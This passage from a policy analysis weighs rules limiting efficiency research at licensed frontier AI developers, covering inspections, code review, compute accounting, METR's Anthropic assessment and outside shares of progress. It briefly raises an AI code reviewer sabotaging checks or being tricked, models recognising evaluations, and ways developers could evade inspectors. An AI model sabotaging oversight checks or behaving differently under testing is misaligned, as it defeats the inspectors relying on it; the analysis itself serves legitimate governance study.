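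**A waiting period** causes a single delay. With a two-year wait, covered developers get nothing new for two years and then improve as fast as the public methods do, always two years behind. That could suit a government that needs a fixed time to prepare for more capable models. In the earlier example, licensed developers would stay narrowly ahead, because they have ten times the compute and two years of threefold annual progress is a factor of nine. With a three-year wait, the unlicensed developers would overtake them. Researchers who wanted their work adopted might publish rough drafts early to start the waiting period, and officials would have to decide whether a later correction restarted it.

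**A freeze** gives the largest reduction, and officials could check individual methods by publication date without judging which are dangerous. Patent examiners already search the published literature to decide whether an invention was known before a certain date. But a new combination of old methods can be a major advance. Although the transformer appeared in June 2017, three of its main components (attention, residual connections and layer normalisation) were in the literature by the end of 2016. An official who checked each component separately against a cut-off at the start of 2017 might have approved most of the design. A freeze would also shut out later methods for making models safer unless lawmakers exempted them, and it would create the strongest pressure for repeal as unlicensed companies caught up.

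**An approved list** lets officials admit a safety method and refuse an efficiency method published on the same day, but it requires them to judge methods by subject, which an actor-based rule was supposed to avoid. The list in the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, shows how much they would have to define. It includes network designs, ways of preparing or generating data, training algorithms and ways of dividing work between chips. It excludes techniques that leave a trained model's internal numbers unchanged, such as better prompting, so a covered developer could adopt any outside improvement of that kind without approval.

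Each ruling on whether a method belongs on the list could be worth billions of dollars to a licence holder, and officials would face heavy lobbying over it. A two-year wait avoids most of these disputes but achieves a much smaller reduction than a freeze.

### Can a company ignore what everyone knows?

Every rule except free use requires engineers not to use something they are free to read. American trade-secret law gives some guidance on whether engineers can do this, because courts have long decided what workers may take from one employer to another. An employer can protect a particular formula or process that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the employer takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection doesn't cover a worker's general skill and experience, even if the worker gained them on the job.

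The line is often hard to draw. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), a chemist left a maker of cleaning products and polishes for another company and took formulas he had developed himself. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed him to use them, largely because they came from his own technical skill rather than from secrets his employer had entrusted to him.

For unpublished results, a transfer rule could make a similar distinction. An engineer who moved from a start-up to a covered developer could use a general understanding of how to run large training jobs, but not the start-up's secret method for mixing training data. Enforcement would be harder than in an ordinary trade-secret case, where the former employer has a strong incentive to sue. In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer has paid the former employer for its cooperation, so officials would have to find breaches themselves. Hutchinson reports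 that about $30 million of Microsoft's $650 million payment to Inflection was for a waiver of legal rights related to the hiring.

Trade-secret law doesn't protect public results, and a successful training method soon becomes part of what any competent engineer knows. Someone who has read about the student's filter cannot reliably set it aside when designing another one, and nobody else can tell whether a design choice came from the paper or from experience. Companies have sometimes handled this problem with a clean room, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's code write a replacement from a description of what it does. That wouldn't work for a whole field of research, especially when the developer's own AI agents can search the literature.

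Some useful knowledge also leaves no trace in a developer's code. For example, a paper reporting that a promising idea fails can save a developer thousands of chip-hours because its engineers don't have to test the idea themselves.

A ban on using certain methods in large training runs may be practical, although a ban on knowing about public methods is unworkable. A new network design or training algorithm has to appear in the developer's software, so officials can look for it there without establishing whether the developer copied, bought or rediscovered it. Leaving engineers free to read and discuss research would also make the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment.

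### Reviewing training code

Scher proposes a check of this kind for a general research ban. Before training on a monitored cluster, developers would submit the run, including all its code, to inspectors. The requirement could apply to every run or only to those above a certain size. Inspectors would check that each method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Software could do much of the reading, so inspectors would see less of a company's confidential work.

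The check targets people who do banned research on a small, hidden cluster. They can test ideas there, but they would want a much larger cluster to train a powerful model, and the largest clusters are the easiest for governments to find and monitor. When they submitted their code, the unfamiliar method would reveal the banned research. Scher counts this check among the most valuable of the 28 mechanisms in the paper.

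Under an actor-based rule, an unfamiliar method in a covered developer's run would show that the developer had either adopted a method it may not use or invented one. Because outsiders may develop new methods legally, the method's presence alone would not prove that anyone had done banned research. Reviewers would therefore need a dated record of the methods each developer was allowed to use, and would compare every new run with it.

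Engineers also change their code during a run, for example to recover from a fault. Under the MIRI draft, officials would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and developers would have to report each one they make. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the training facility. This would matter to a covered developer because a leak of its training code would give outsiders its efficiency gains.

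Reviewers can examine only the runs that developers submit, and they can be confident that they have seen every run only if the chips are monitored. Scher acknowledges that a group with a secret data centre could develop a new method and train a model with it there without any reviewer seeing the code. An actor-based rule deliberately leaves a much larger gap, because universities, start-ups and other unlicensed developers can openly train on unmonitored chips.

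A covered developer could exploit this gap by importing products instead of methods. An unlicensed supplier could run the student's filter on its own computers and sell the cleaned text to anyone, so the filter would never appear in the developer's training code. Inspectors could also examine the data, but Scher expects data improvements to be hard to detect, and the techniques for proving which data a developer trained a model on need more research.

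Finished models are a bigger problem. Suppose an unlicensed group uses new methods to train a very good model just below the licensing threshold and releases it publicly. A covered developer could download the model and continue training it with old, permitted methods. Code reviewers would find nothing unusual, although the developer would have gained most of the benefit of the new methods. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring covered developers to start from their own models or from models that were public before the cut-off date. They would also need to restrict training on the outputs of newer outside models, since distillation can transfer many of the same abilities without copying any code.

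## Checking compliance at a short list of developers

The main argument for an actor-based rule is that inspectors would have only a few companies to watch. To enforce any research restriction, inspectors must determine whether it applies to a particular organisation, whether that organisation's work is forbidden, and whether anyone is hiding forbidden work elsewhere. A short list of developers helps more with some of these tasks than with others.

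| What inspectors must establish | Ban on a subject, for everyone | Rule for licensed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind this organisation? | Always | Usually clear from the licence; harder for affiliates and funded projects |
| Is this work forbidden? | Officials must judge each project | The same judgement under a subject test; mostly accounting under a compute budget |
| Is anyone hiding research elsewhere? | Anyone with a few chips might be | Only work by or for a covered developer matters |

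An actor-based rule reduces inspectors' work most in the search for hidden research, because it makes most of that research legal. A professor who tests training methods on eight H100s would break a general ban, and inspectors would struggle to find her. Under an actor-based rule, they have no reason to look for her, although her research still produces results.

Inspectors will find it easier to decide whether work is forbidden only if lawmakers choose a blunt test, such as a limit on total R&D compute. An inspector who must judge whether a data filter serves efficiency or safety faces the same problem at OpenAI as at a university, although OpenAI probably keeps better records.

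### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban, in four groups. Eight, including whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations, are for finding or deterring secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five to monitored chips. The last three would keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. Scher notes that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, verify nothing by themselves but would still give other governments more confidence.

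The catalogue assumes an international agreement like the MIRI draft. For the checks on chips, it also assumes that authorities have located and are monitoring the vast majority of AI chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that matters at the frontier, and expects criminal penalties to scare most of them away from banned work. Scher guesses informally that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. An actor-based rule would not deter outsiders, since their research stays legal, and it gives officials no reason to monitor their chips.

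Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, rogue academics with few resources, and established, generally law-abiding companies that inspectors already know about. An actor-based rule deals mainly with the established companies, which are probably the easiest to check. Scher is unsure how well governments could verify a full ban and regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Automated research could make that problem worse, because a secret project that now needs rare experts as well as chips might then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

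### Inspecting a declared developer

If engineers at a covered developer secretly tested a new filter for duplicate text, which the rule forbids, several of Scher's mechanisms might catch them.

One option is to station auditors at the company full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could question staff and notice when a team's work didn't match its description. But a few people can't follow thousands of experiments, and a test of the filter would look much like any other job on the cluster.

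An AI reviewer could screen all of the company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. It would have a good chance of finding the filter in the company's main code, but it might not be able to tell what the filter was for, because software that removes repeated text can resemble software that removes dangerous text. Inspectors would also need to know that the review happened every time, that nobody had tricked the reviewer, and that the reviewer wasn't sabotaging the check. The reviewer would miss code on an engineer's own laptop, so Scher also suggests installing monitoring software on work devices and, if that isn't enough, using secure offices where staff can't bring personal devices.

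Scher rates automated code review and inference monitoring as the best methods for declared organisations. In inference monitoring, classifiers would check what staff and AI agents ask the company's models to do during inference (the running of a trained model). Many AI companies already use similar classifiers to detect misuse, and adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy. But proving to an outsider that the classifiers cover every chip would be hard, and users could disguise their requests.

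Pre-registration would require engineers to submit research plans before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also remove an excuse, since a company caught doing forbidden work would have to either show that officials approved it by mistake or admit that it bypassed the process. But nobody can reliably predict what a research project will lead to, and the engineers could register the filter as routine data cleaning. An engineer may also try several ideas in a day, so screening would need to be much faster than the reviews that hospitals and drug companies face. Scher thinks automation could make this possible.

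Record-keeping is less intrusive. The company would preserve meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs, and give inspectors the ones they request. A cryptographically signed ledger of its code would make the history hard to alter. Inspectors could compare the records with the company's products and question any model that the recorded methods could not have produced. Inspectors could not learn much about work that nobody wrote down.

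The company could also have to submit signed statements, from perhaps five or more employees in different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. This would follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for lying. Scher considers such statements cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary. They would at least make the signers ask questions first. They would also work well with rewards for whistleblowers, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Employees are the most likely source of evidence about a deliberate conspiracy at a large company, though there will be fewer witnesses as AI agents take over more of the work.

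Evaluators could also test new models for gains that the developer's records don't explain. Under the MIRI draft, compute and methods would both stay roughly fixed, so a much better model would suggest a violation. Under an actor-based rule that lets developers use public results, the improvement might come from a published paper. The evidence would be stronger if the law froze the methods that covered developers may use. Even then, evaluators would miss a developer that trained an equally good model with a third of the compute, unless they compared its scores with audited figures for training compute. Scher adds that researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A surprising score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach.

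All these checks would work alongside the review of training code for unfamiliar methods.

### Estimating research compute by subtraction

If the rule limits R&D compute, inspectors can estimate it by subtracting other uses from a company's total capacity. An outsider might estimate total capacity from chip purchases and electricity use, and customer use from sales and prices.

Suppose the developer with two million H100-equivalent chips comes under a cap that allows 400,000 chips for research, and it moves the chips it can no longer use for research to serving customers. Suppose also that, both before and after the cap, the outsider's estimate could be wrong by 10% for total capacity and 25% for customer use.

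| | Before the cap | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Serving customers | 400,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Monitoring misuse, and idle | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Left for research | 1,400,000 | 400,000 |
| Range of the outsider's estimate | 1.1 to 1.7 million | 0 to 950,000 |

Before the cap, the estimate is good enough to show that research takes most of the chips, but under the cap it can't distinguish a company that has stopped all research from one using more than twice its allowance. Subtraction is least accurate when research uses few chips compared with everything else, as it does under a strict cap.

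Inspectors therefore need the company's own logs. In the system Dean and Larsen propose, the company records who ran each job, the chip type and the chip-hours. For research jobs, it also records the code and data used, and for customer jobs, whether the conversations will be used for training. The company then sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities. An outside auditor checks the result. If a customer's contract forbids the company to keep conversations, the log would contain no transcripts of them, so the auditor would have less evidence.

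Misclassification can still cause large errors. Suppose 5% of the computing logged as customer service under the cap actually produces training data for the developer, perhaps through a friendly company posing as a customer. That is 70,000 chips, so the developer's research uses 470,000, or 17.5% more than the law allows. Before the cap, the same 5% would have been 20,000 chips, or 1.4% of its research compute.

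Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to game it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, it comes to 120,000 chips for this developer, or 30% of its research allowance. A cap could still work with an error of that size if lawmakers set it a little lower, but a ban on efficiency research could not, because 120,000 chips could run 15,000 eight-chip experiments at once.

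### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's assessment of whether AI has accelerated research at Anthropic is the best evidence of what an outsider can establish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

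Anthropic also supplied figures on training, including the compute used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one, as Mowshowitz (2026) records in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An inspector of R&D compute would need much of this. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

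METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

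The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than the speed. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the AI share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. An inspector who had to work out how much of a model's improvement came from forbidden research would face the same uncertainty, even with good access, while one checking a compute budget would only have to count chips.

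The assessment also shows why officials shouldn't rely on companies' own summaries. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when AI doubles the rate of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in a confidential version of the report the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report, partly for relying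 on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

The public can check only some of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The redacted material includes the analysis of what might slow progress and, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss. Government inspectors could reach a decision without publishing the evidence, but rival companies would have to trust the inspectors.

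Anthropic also invited METR in and had no legal limit to evade. The assessment shows what a few people can learn from a cooperative company in three months, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could learn from a company that wants to hide something.

### Google DeepMind's own account

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

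In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

The two statements could both be true. AI may have contributed to particular models without yet changing the long-run trend, or its contribution may have grown during the autumn. An outsider would need internal data like METR's to find out. The companies also chose their own measures, so a regulator couldn't use the statements to compare Anthropic with DeepMind. A licence should therefore specify what developers report and how they calculate it.

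### How many inspectors?

METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it once a year at five to ten companies would take three to six full-time staff, and keeping a team of the same size at each company permanently would take 13 to 25. These are minimums, because inspectors would have to look for concealed work as well as analyse what a company gave them.

Another way to estimate the burden is by the number of researchers. Scher cites a range from thousands (the technical staff of frontier companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies). The table uses illustrative numbers from that range and assumes one inspector for every 100 people.

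| Whom inspectors watch | People | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at five to ten frontier developers | 5,000 | 50 |
| Everyone likely to advance frontier AI | 50,000 | 500 |
| All software engineers and AI chip company staff | 20 million | 200,000 |

With a short list, inspectors at least know which companies to visit. Otherwise, officials would have to pick out the 50,000 people from millions of others. Eight H100s are enough for many useful experiments, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If officials already knew who the 50,000 people were, the short list would save little money, because a government could easily afford 500 inspectors.

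To enforce the rules on funding and transfer, however, inspectors would also have to look outside those companies at grants, contracts and acquisitions, and they might have to keep track of former staff. If each of ten developers supported as many academic projects as Amazon did in its recent round of 63 awards, inspectors would have 630 sets of outside records to compare with the developers' payments. Automated checks would help, but enforcing an actor-based rule would still take considerably more staff than the table's first row suggests.

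### Privacy and trade secrets

Employees could reasonably object to software that records what they do all day, and customers to auditors who read their conversations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The usual reply is that software can screen the material and involve a person only when it finds a likely violation. That protects people only if the software makes few mistakes and somebody independent controls what it looks for. A stronger defense of an actor-based rule is that it leaves most researchers alone. Staff at a few wealthy companies would accept monitoring as a condition of their jobs, while academics and independent programmers would not have to.

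The companies' main objection is that inspectors could leak trade secrets. A leak would harm the company commercially, and under an actor-based rule it would also spread the efficiency gains that the rule was meant to slow, because unlicensed developers could legally use the leaked methods.

The AI Futures Project takes the opposite approach in Plan A, its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under its "total research transparency", everyone could see almost anything that one AI researcher can see. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that this would make violations almost trivial to spot, because rival companies' experts could look for them. She concedes that it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. Plan A would at least regulate both countries' frontier developers together.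 If a rule bound only a few licensed companies, publishing their methods would defeat its purpose, because everyone else would be free to use them.

Its inspectors would therefore have to work in secret, which makes them less effective. For an earlier METR report on several companies, Cotra and her colleagues had to justify each question in advance, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss what the companies had disclosed. When more experts saw the material, they raised many points the group had missed.

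Cotra prefers embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company and can follow up on what they find. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. A licensing agency could require the same of every covered developer, and let inspectors at different companies discuss suspicious findings in a secure setting. Each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, but with five to ten companies the group of inspectors could stay small.

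## How much efficiency progress comes from outside the covered developers

Even perfect inspection of covered developers would not restrict anyone else's research. How much that matters depends on the outside share, the part of efficiency progress that comes from people the rule does not bind. Nobody appears to have measured this share directly. Estimates based on published data range from about a tenth to almost half, depending mainly on whether one counts methods or weights them by the compute they save.

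### Where two leading models got their methods

Scher's figure that around half the innovations needed less than eight H100s comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 methods used in the main training of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations in the paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half of the 36 would also have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to the amount used to train GPT-2.

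By Barnett's figures, 18 of the 36 methods took fewer than 10²¹ operations to develop, which eight H100s could perform in under two days at full speed. Nine of those 18 took almost no computation. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so engineers needed many chips to test them, but only briefly.

Universities produced seven of the 36 methods, or 19%. Six of those seven took less than 10²¹ operations, compared with 12 of the 29 from industry. If the rule bound only American frontier developers, companies in other countries would also be outsiders, raising the outside total to 16, or 44%. That probably overstates foreign companies' contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods in its model. Without those five, outsiders account for 11 of 31, or 35%. But the outside share could also be higher, because several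 of the American methods came from Nvidia and Microsoft, which might not need a licence.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. The total compute used also includes failed attempts and later tests on larger models. But researchers who were short of chips would probably have used them more carefully. The list also leaves out post-training and anything that companies keep secret.

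Research is becoming more expensive too. Among methods that took a significant number of operations, the number grew about 2.5-fold a year. All eight methods from 2024 took more than 2 × 10²¹ operations, and only one of them came from a university. If the trend continues to 2028, the median will be 10²⁴ operations and the typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁴ operations would cost at least $560,000. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but most university groups could not.

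### Why cheap ideas can have expensive benefits

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* seems to point the other way, because it attributes most of the gain to methods that work best in large training runs. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

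Extrapolating this widening gap to the training budgets of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. The other improvements that the study could account for together contribute only a factor of 2.6.

The two studies are compatible because Barnett estimates how much compute it took to first test an idea, while the other study estimates how much the idea improved efficiency in a large model. A student with eight chips could have invented the transformer, but only a developer with an enormous cluster could get the 352-fold gain.

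It is less clear whether the student would have noticed the idea's value. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. The methods expected to help at any scale cut the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold when combined. Those expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller model worse and at best broke even on the larger one. A student who saw these last results would probably have given up on the idea.

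The transformer's value was easier to recognise. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the figures in the original 2017 paper that it cut the compute needed for machine translation by a factor of 20 to 50. Its inventors could see a large gain immediately, though they couldn't know how much it would grow. So a lack of chips is a more reliable limit on who can benefit from an idea than on who can find one.

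The outside share is much smaller when methods are weighted by the compute they save. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling both came from Google's laboratories, and on a logarithmic scale they account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the study reconstructs, which leaves at most 12% for outsiders. The total gain may be larger, since the 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. If outsiders also produced all of the unexplained difference, their share would be 28%.

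| How one estimates the outside share | Result |
|---|---|
| Universities' share of Barnett's 36 methods | 19% |
| Universities and foreign companies, without DeepSeek's own five methods | 35% |
| Universities and foreign companies, all 36 methods | 44% |
| By compute saved, with a total gain of 3,360-fold | 12% at most |
| By compute saved, with a total gain of 22,000-fold | 28% at most |

The weighted figures attribute the transformer entirely to Google, although its designers combined components that others had already published. The figures also apply only to large models. For small models, at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be as little as 20-fold, and the two Google methods would account for a smaller share of it. A rule that stopped research at Google would therefore have slowed progress in large models more than in small ones.

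### Earlier studies of companies and universities

Older studies give industry an even larger role, but they mostly count models. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models in 2022, while academic teams produced two. Besiroglu and colleagues found that universities built only one of that year's 23 models with more than a billion parameters by themselves. A university can invent a method without training a large model, so these counts are weak evidence of where methods come from.

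*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) identifies 26 innovations behind the ten largest well-documented language models of mid-2023, and credits 14 to Google, five to OpenAI and three to Meta. Because the aim was to compare companies, the list leaves out innovations that came only from universities, such as the widely used Adam optimiser. It therefore shows how concentrated industrial research was, but can't be used to calculate the share of innovations that came from outside the covered developers.

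### Shared progress and company secrets

The outside share also doesn't measure how quickly methods spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separated the progress that all developers share from the advantages that particular companies keep. It compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. A statistical model then estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the release date, the developer, and anything peculiar to that model. It attributed improvement across all developers to the release date, and a company's consistently better scores with the same compute to the developer.

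Progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But at the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, because the compute used for the best model grew almost 5,000-fold.

Under a compute cap, developers could no longer improve their models by adding compute, so the results for smaller models are more relevant. Among major developers, the compute needed to pass a low threshold on the test fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific advantages contributing about equally. This suggests that a covered developer that gave up its own research, but could use all the knowledge its rivals had in common, might keep about half of its efficiency gains.

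That estimate is shaky. The 50-fold figure compares a Google model with one that Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model, and it excludes the compute used to train the larger model. The estimated advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic are also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because the data include few of their models and rely on outsiders' guesses about compute.

Shared progress does not necessarily come from outside the covered developers. If Google publishes a method and everyone adopts it, Mertens and colleagues count the gain as shared, but an actor-based rule could have stopped the research. The half of progress that developers might keep would shrink over time if covered developers had nothing new to publish.

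### Five methods from origin to use

Tracing individual methods shows where a rule could have applied. Suppose an American actor-based rule had always been in force and had covered Google.

In June 2017, Google researchers introduced the **transformer**, the design that both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine whose eight chips together were slower than one H100. A ban on all model research would have stopped them, and so would a subject test if officials had understood what the work was for. A budget for research compute would not have stopped them, because the experiments were so small.

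**Chinchilla scaling** came from Google's DeepMind in 2022. An earlier rule from OpenAI, which was wrong partly because it was based on small models, had led developers to train large models on too little data. DeepMind's experiments took about 10²³ operations, so even a compute budget would have forced the company to weigh them against other work. An outsider could repeat them now for perhaps $150,000 of chip time, but few universities could have done so in 2022.

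**FlashAttention** came from an American university team, also in 2022. A transformer compares each piece of text with the others, and older software repeatedly moved the results in and out of the chip's slower memory. FlashAttention works in small blocks that fit in the fast memory, so it gets the same answer sooner. The team's hardware was about as fast as two or three H100s. The rule would not have applied to the team unless a covered developer had paid for the project. Meta later used the method in Llama 3. FlashAttention saves time rather than operations, so a law that counts only operations might not cover it.

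DeepSeek introduced **latent attention** in May 2024 and used it again in DeepSeek-V3. The method compresses the information a language model stores about the text it has already read, so that it takes less memory. The experiments took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. An American rule would not have applied to DeepSeek, and an American developer could have learned the method from the paper.

Muon began in an online contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It is an optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how to adjust a model's internal numbers after each batch of examples. The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each number separately. Muon treats a whole table of numbers together and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimiser gets over 30% more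 out of each training example. According to a blog post by varunneal, contestants have since cut the record training time from 45 minutes to about 2.2, partly by refining Muon.

Muon needed changes before it worked well in large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), researchers added a standard technique that keeps the model's numbers from growing too large, and adjusted the size of Muon's steps. They demonstrated the result on Moonlight, a model trained on 5.7 trillion pieces of text using roughly 10²³ operations. *MeqMuon* (2026) traces the method from there to two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. The rule would not have stopped the contest or the Chinese companies. But a covered developer that wanted to use the original version would have needed permission to test and adapt it.

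| Method | Origin | Operations in the first experiments | Would the rule have stopped the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Yes, under a research ban; no, under a compute budget |
| Chinchilla scaling | DeepMind | 10²³ | Yes, under a research ban; perhaps, under a compute budget |
| FlashAttention | University team | 6 × 10²⁰ | No, unless a covered developer funded it |
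| Latent attention | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10²³ | No |
| Muon | Online contest | Unknown, but the test model was small | No |

Five well-known methods are too few to estimate the outside share reliably, but they illustrate why the counted and weighted estimates differ. The rule would have caught only two of the five, but those two produced most of the measured gain. Only the rule's transfer provisions could have kept the other three out of covered developers' models.

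### A simple model of leakage

A short formula can combine the outside share with the other ways that progress escapes the rule. It needs four quantities:

- *g* is the yearly rate of efficiency progress without the rule, as a natural logarithm. For threefold progress, *g* is about 1.1.
- *s* is the outside share.
- *r* is relocation, the fraction of covered developers' research that moves outside because of the rule, for example when staff leave to found a company.
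- *u* is take-up, the fraction of outside progress that covered developers are able and allowed to adopt.

If covered developers stop all their own efficiency research, their new rate of progress is

*g* × *u* × [*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)]

The bracketed term is the share of research that continues. Outsiders already produced *s*. Covered developers produced the remaining 1 − *s*, and only the fraction *r* that moves outside them continues. Multiplying by *u* gives the part that covered developers can use.

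Suppose that outsiders produce 30% of progress, a fifth of covered research relocates, and covered developers can use all the resulting work. Progress then continues at 44% of its former rate (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44). Efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold, and a tenfold gain takes 4.8 years instead of 2.1. If covered developers can adopt only half of that work, a tenfold gain takes 9.5 years.

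| Outside share | Relocation | Take-up | Yearly gain | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | 3.0× | 2.1 |
| 12% | None | All | 1.1× | 17.5 |
| 12% | 20% | All | 1.4× | 7.1 |
| 30% | 20% | All | 1.6× | 4.8 |
| 30% | 20% | Half | 1.3× | 9.5 |
| 44% | 20% | All | 1.8× | 3.8 |
| 44% | 50% | All | 2.2× | 2.9 |

Relocation matters most when the outside share is small, because covered developers then have more research that could move. With an outside share of 12%, moving a fifth of the covered developers' work outside cuts the delay by more than half.

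Low take-up also helps outsiders catch up. In the example with half take-up, outsiders' efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year and covered developers' improves 1.3-fold. At those rates, a covered developer with ten times as much compute as its nearest outside rival would lose its lead after about 9.5 years.

### What could break the model

The formula assumes that covered developers obey completely, but a compute budget would let them continue some research. If they still made 30% of their former progress, in addition to the 20% that relocates, the yearly gain in the main example would rise from 1.6-fold to about twofold.

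It also assumes that relocated researchers are as productive as before, although they may lose access to large clusters and colleagues. Take-up may also vary by method, because some innovations may suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and software, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams disproportionately cite other industry teams, so covered developers may also overlook useful work.

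A bigger problem is that outside research depends on covered developers' work. FlashAttention and Muon both improve on the transformer, which Google published. Universities also study models that companies release, and *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) describes Google's chips and cloud services as a "digital laboratory" for academics. If half of outside progress needed new results from covered developers, a tenfold gain in the main example would take 7.2 years instead of 4.8. The effect would probably build slowly, because outsiders could keep working from what the companies had already published.

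Outsiders might also discover some of what covered developers would have found without the restrictions. In historical records, credit goes to whoever published first, even if someone else was a few months behind. The outside share of past advances therefore understates what outsiders could do alone, especially for methods that take few resources to develop.

The most important assumption is that progress settles at a constant, lower rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard economic model in which improvements usually get harder to find as a technology advances. In a simple version, the yearly percentage gain is proportional to research effort divided by the efficiency already reached, so research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling.

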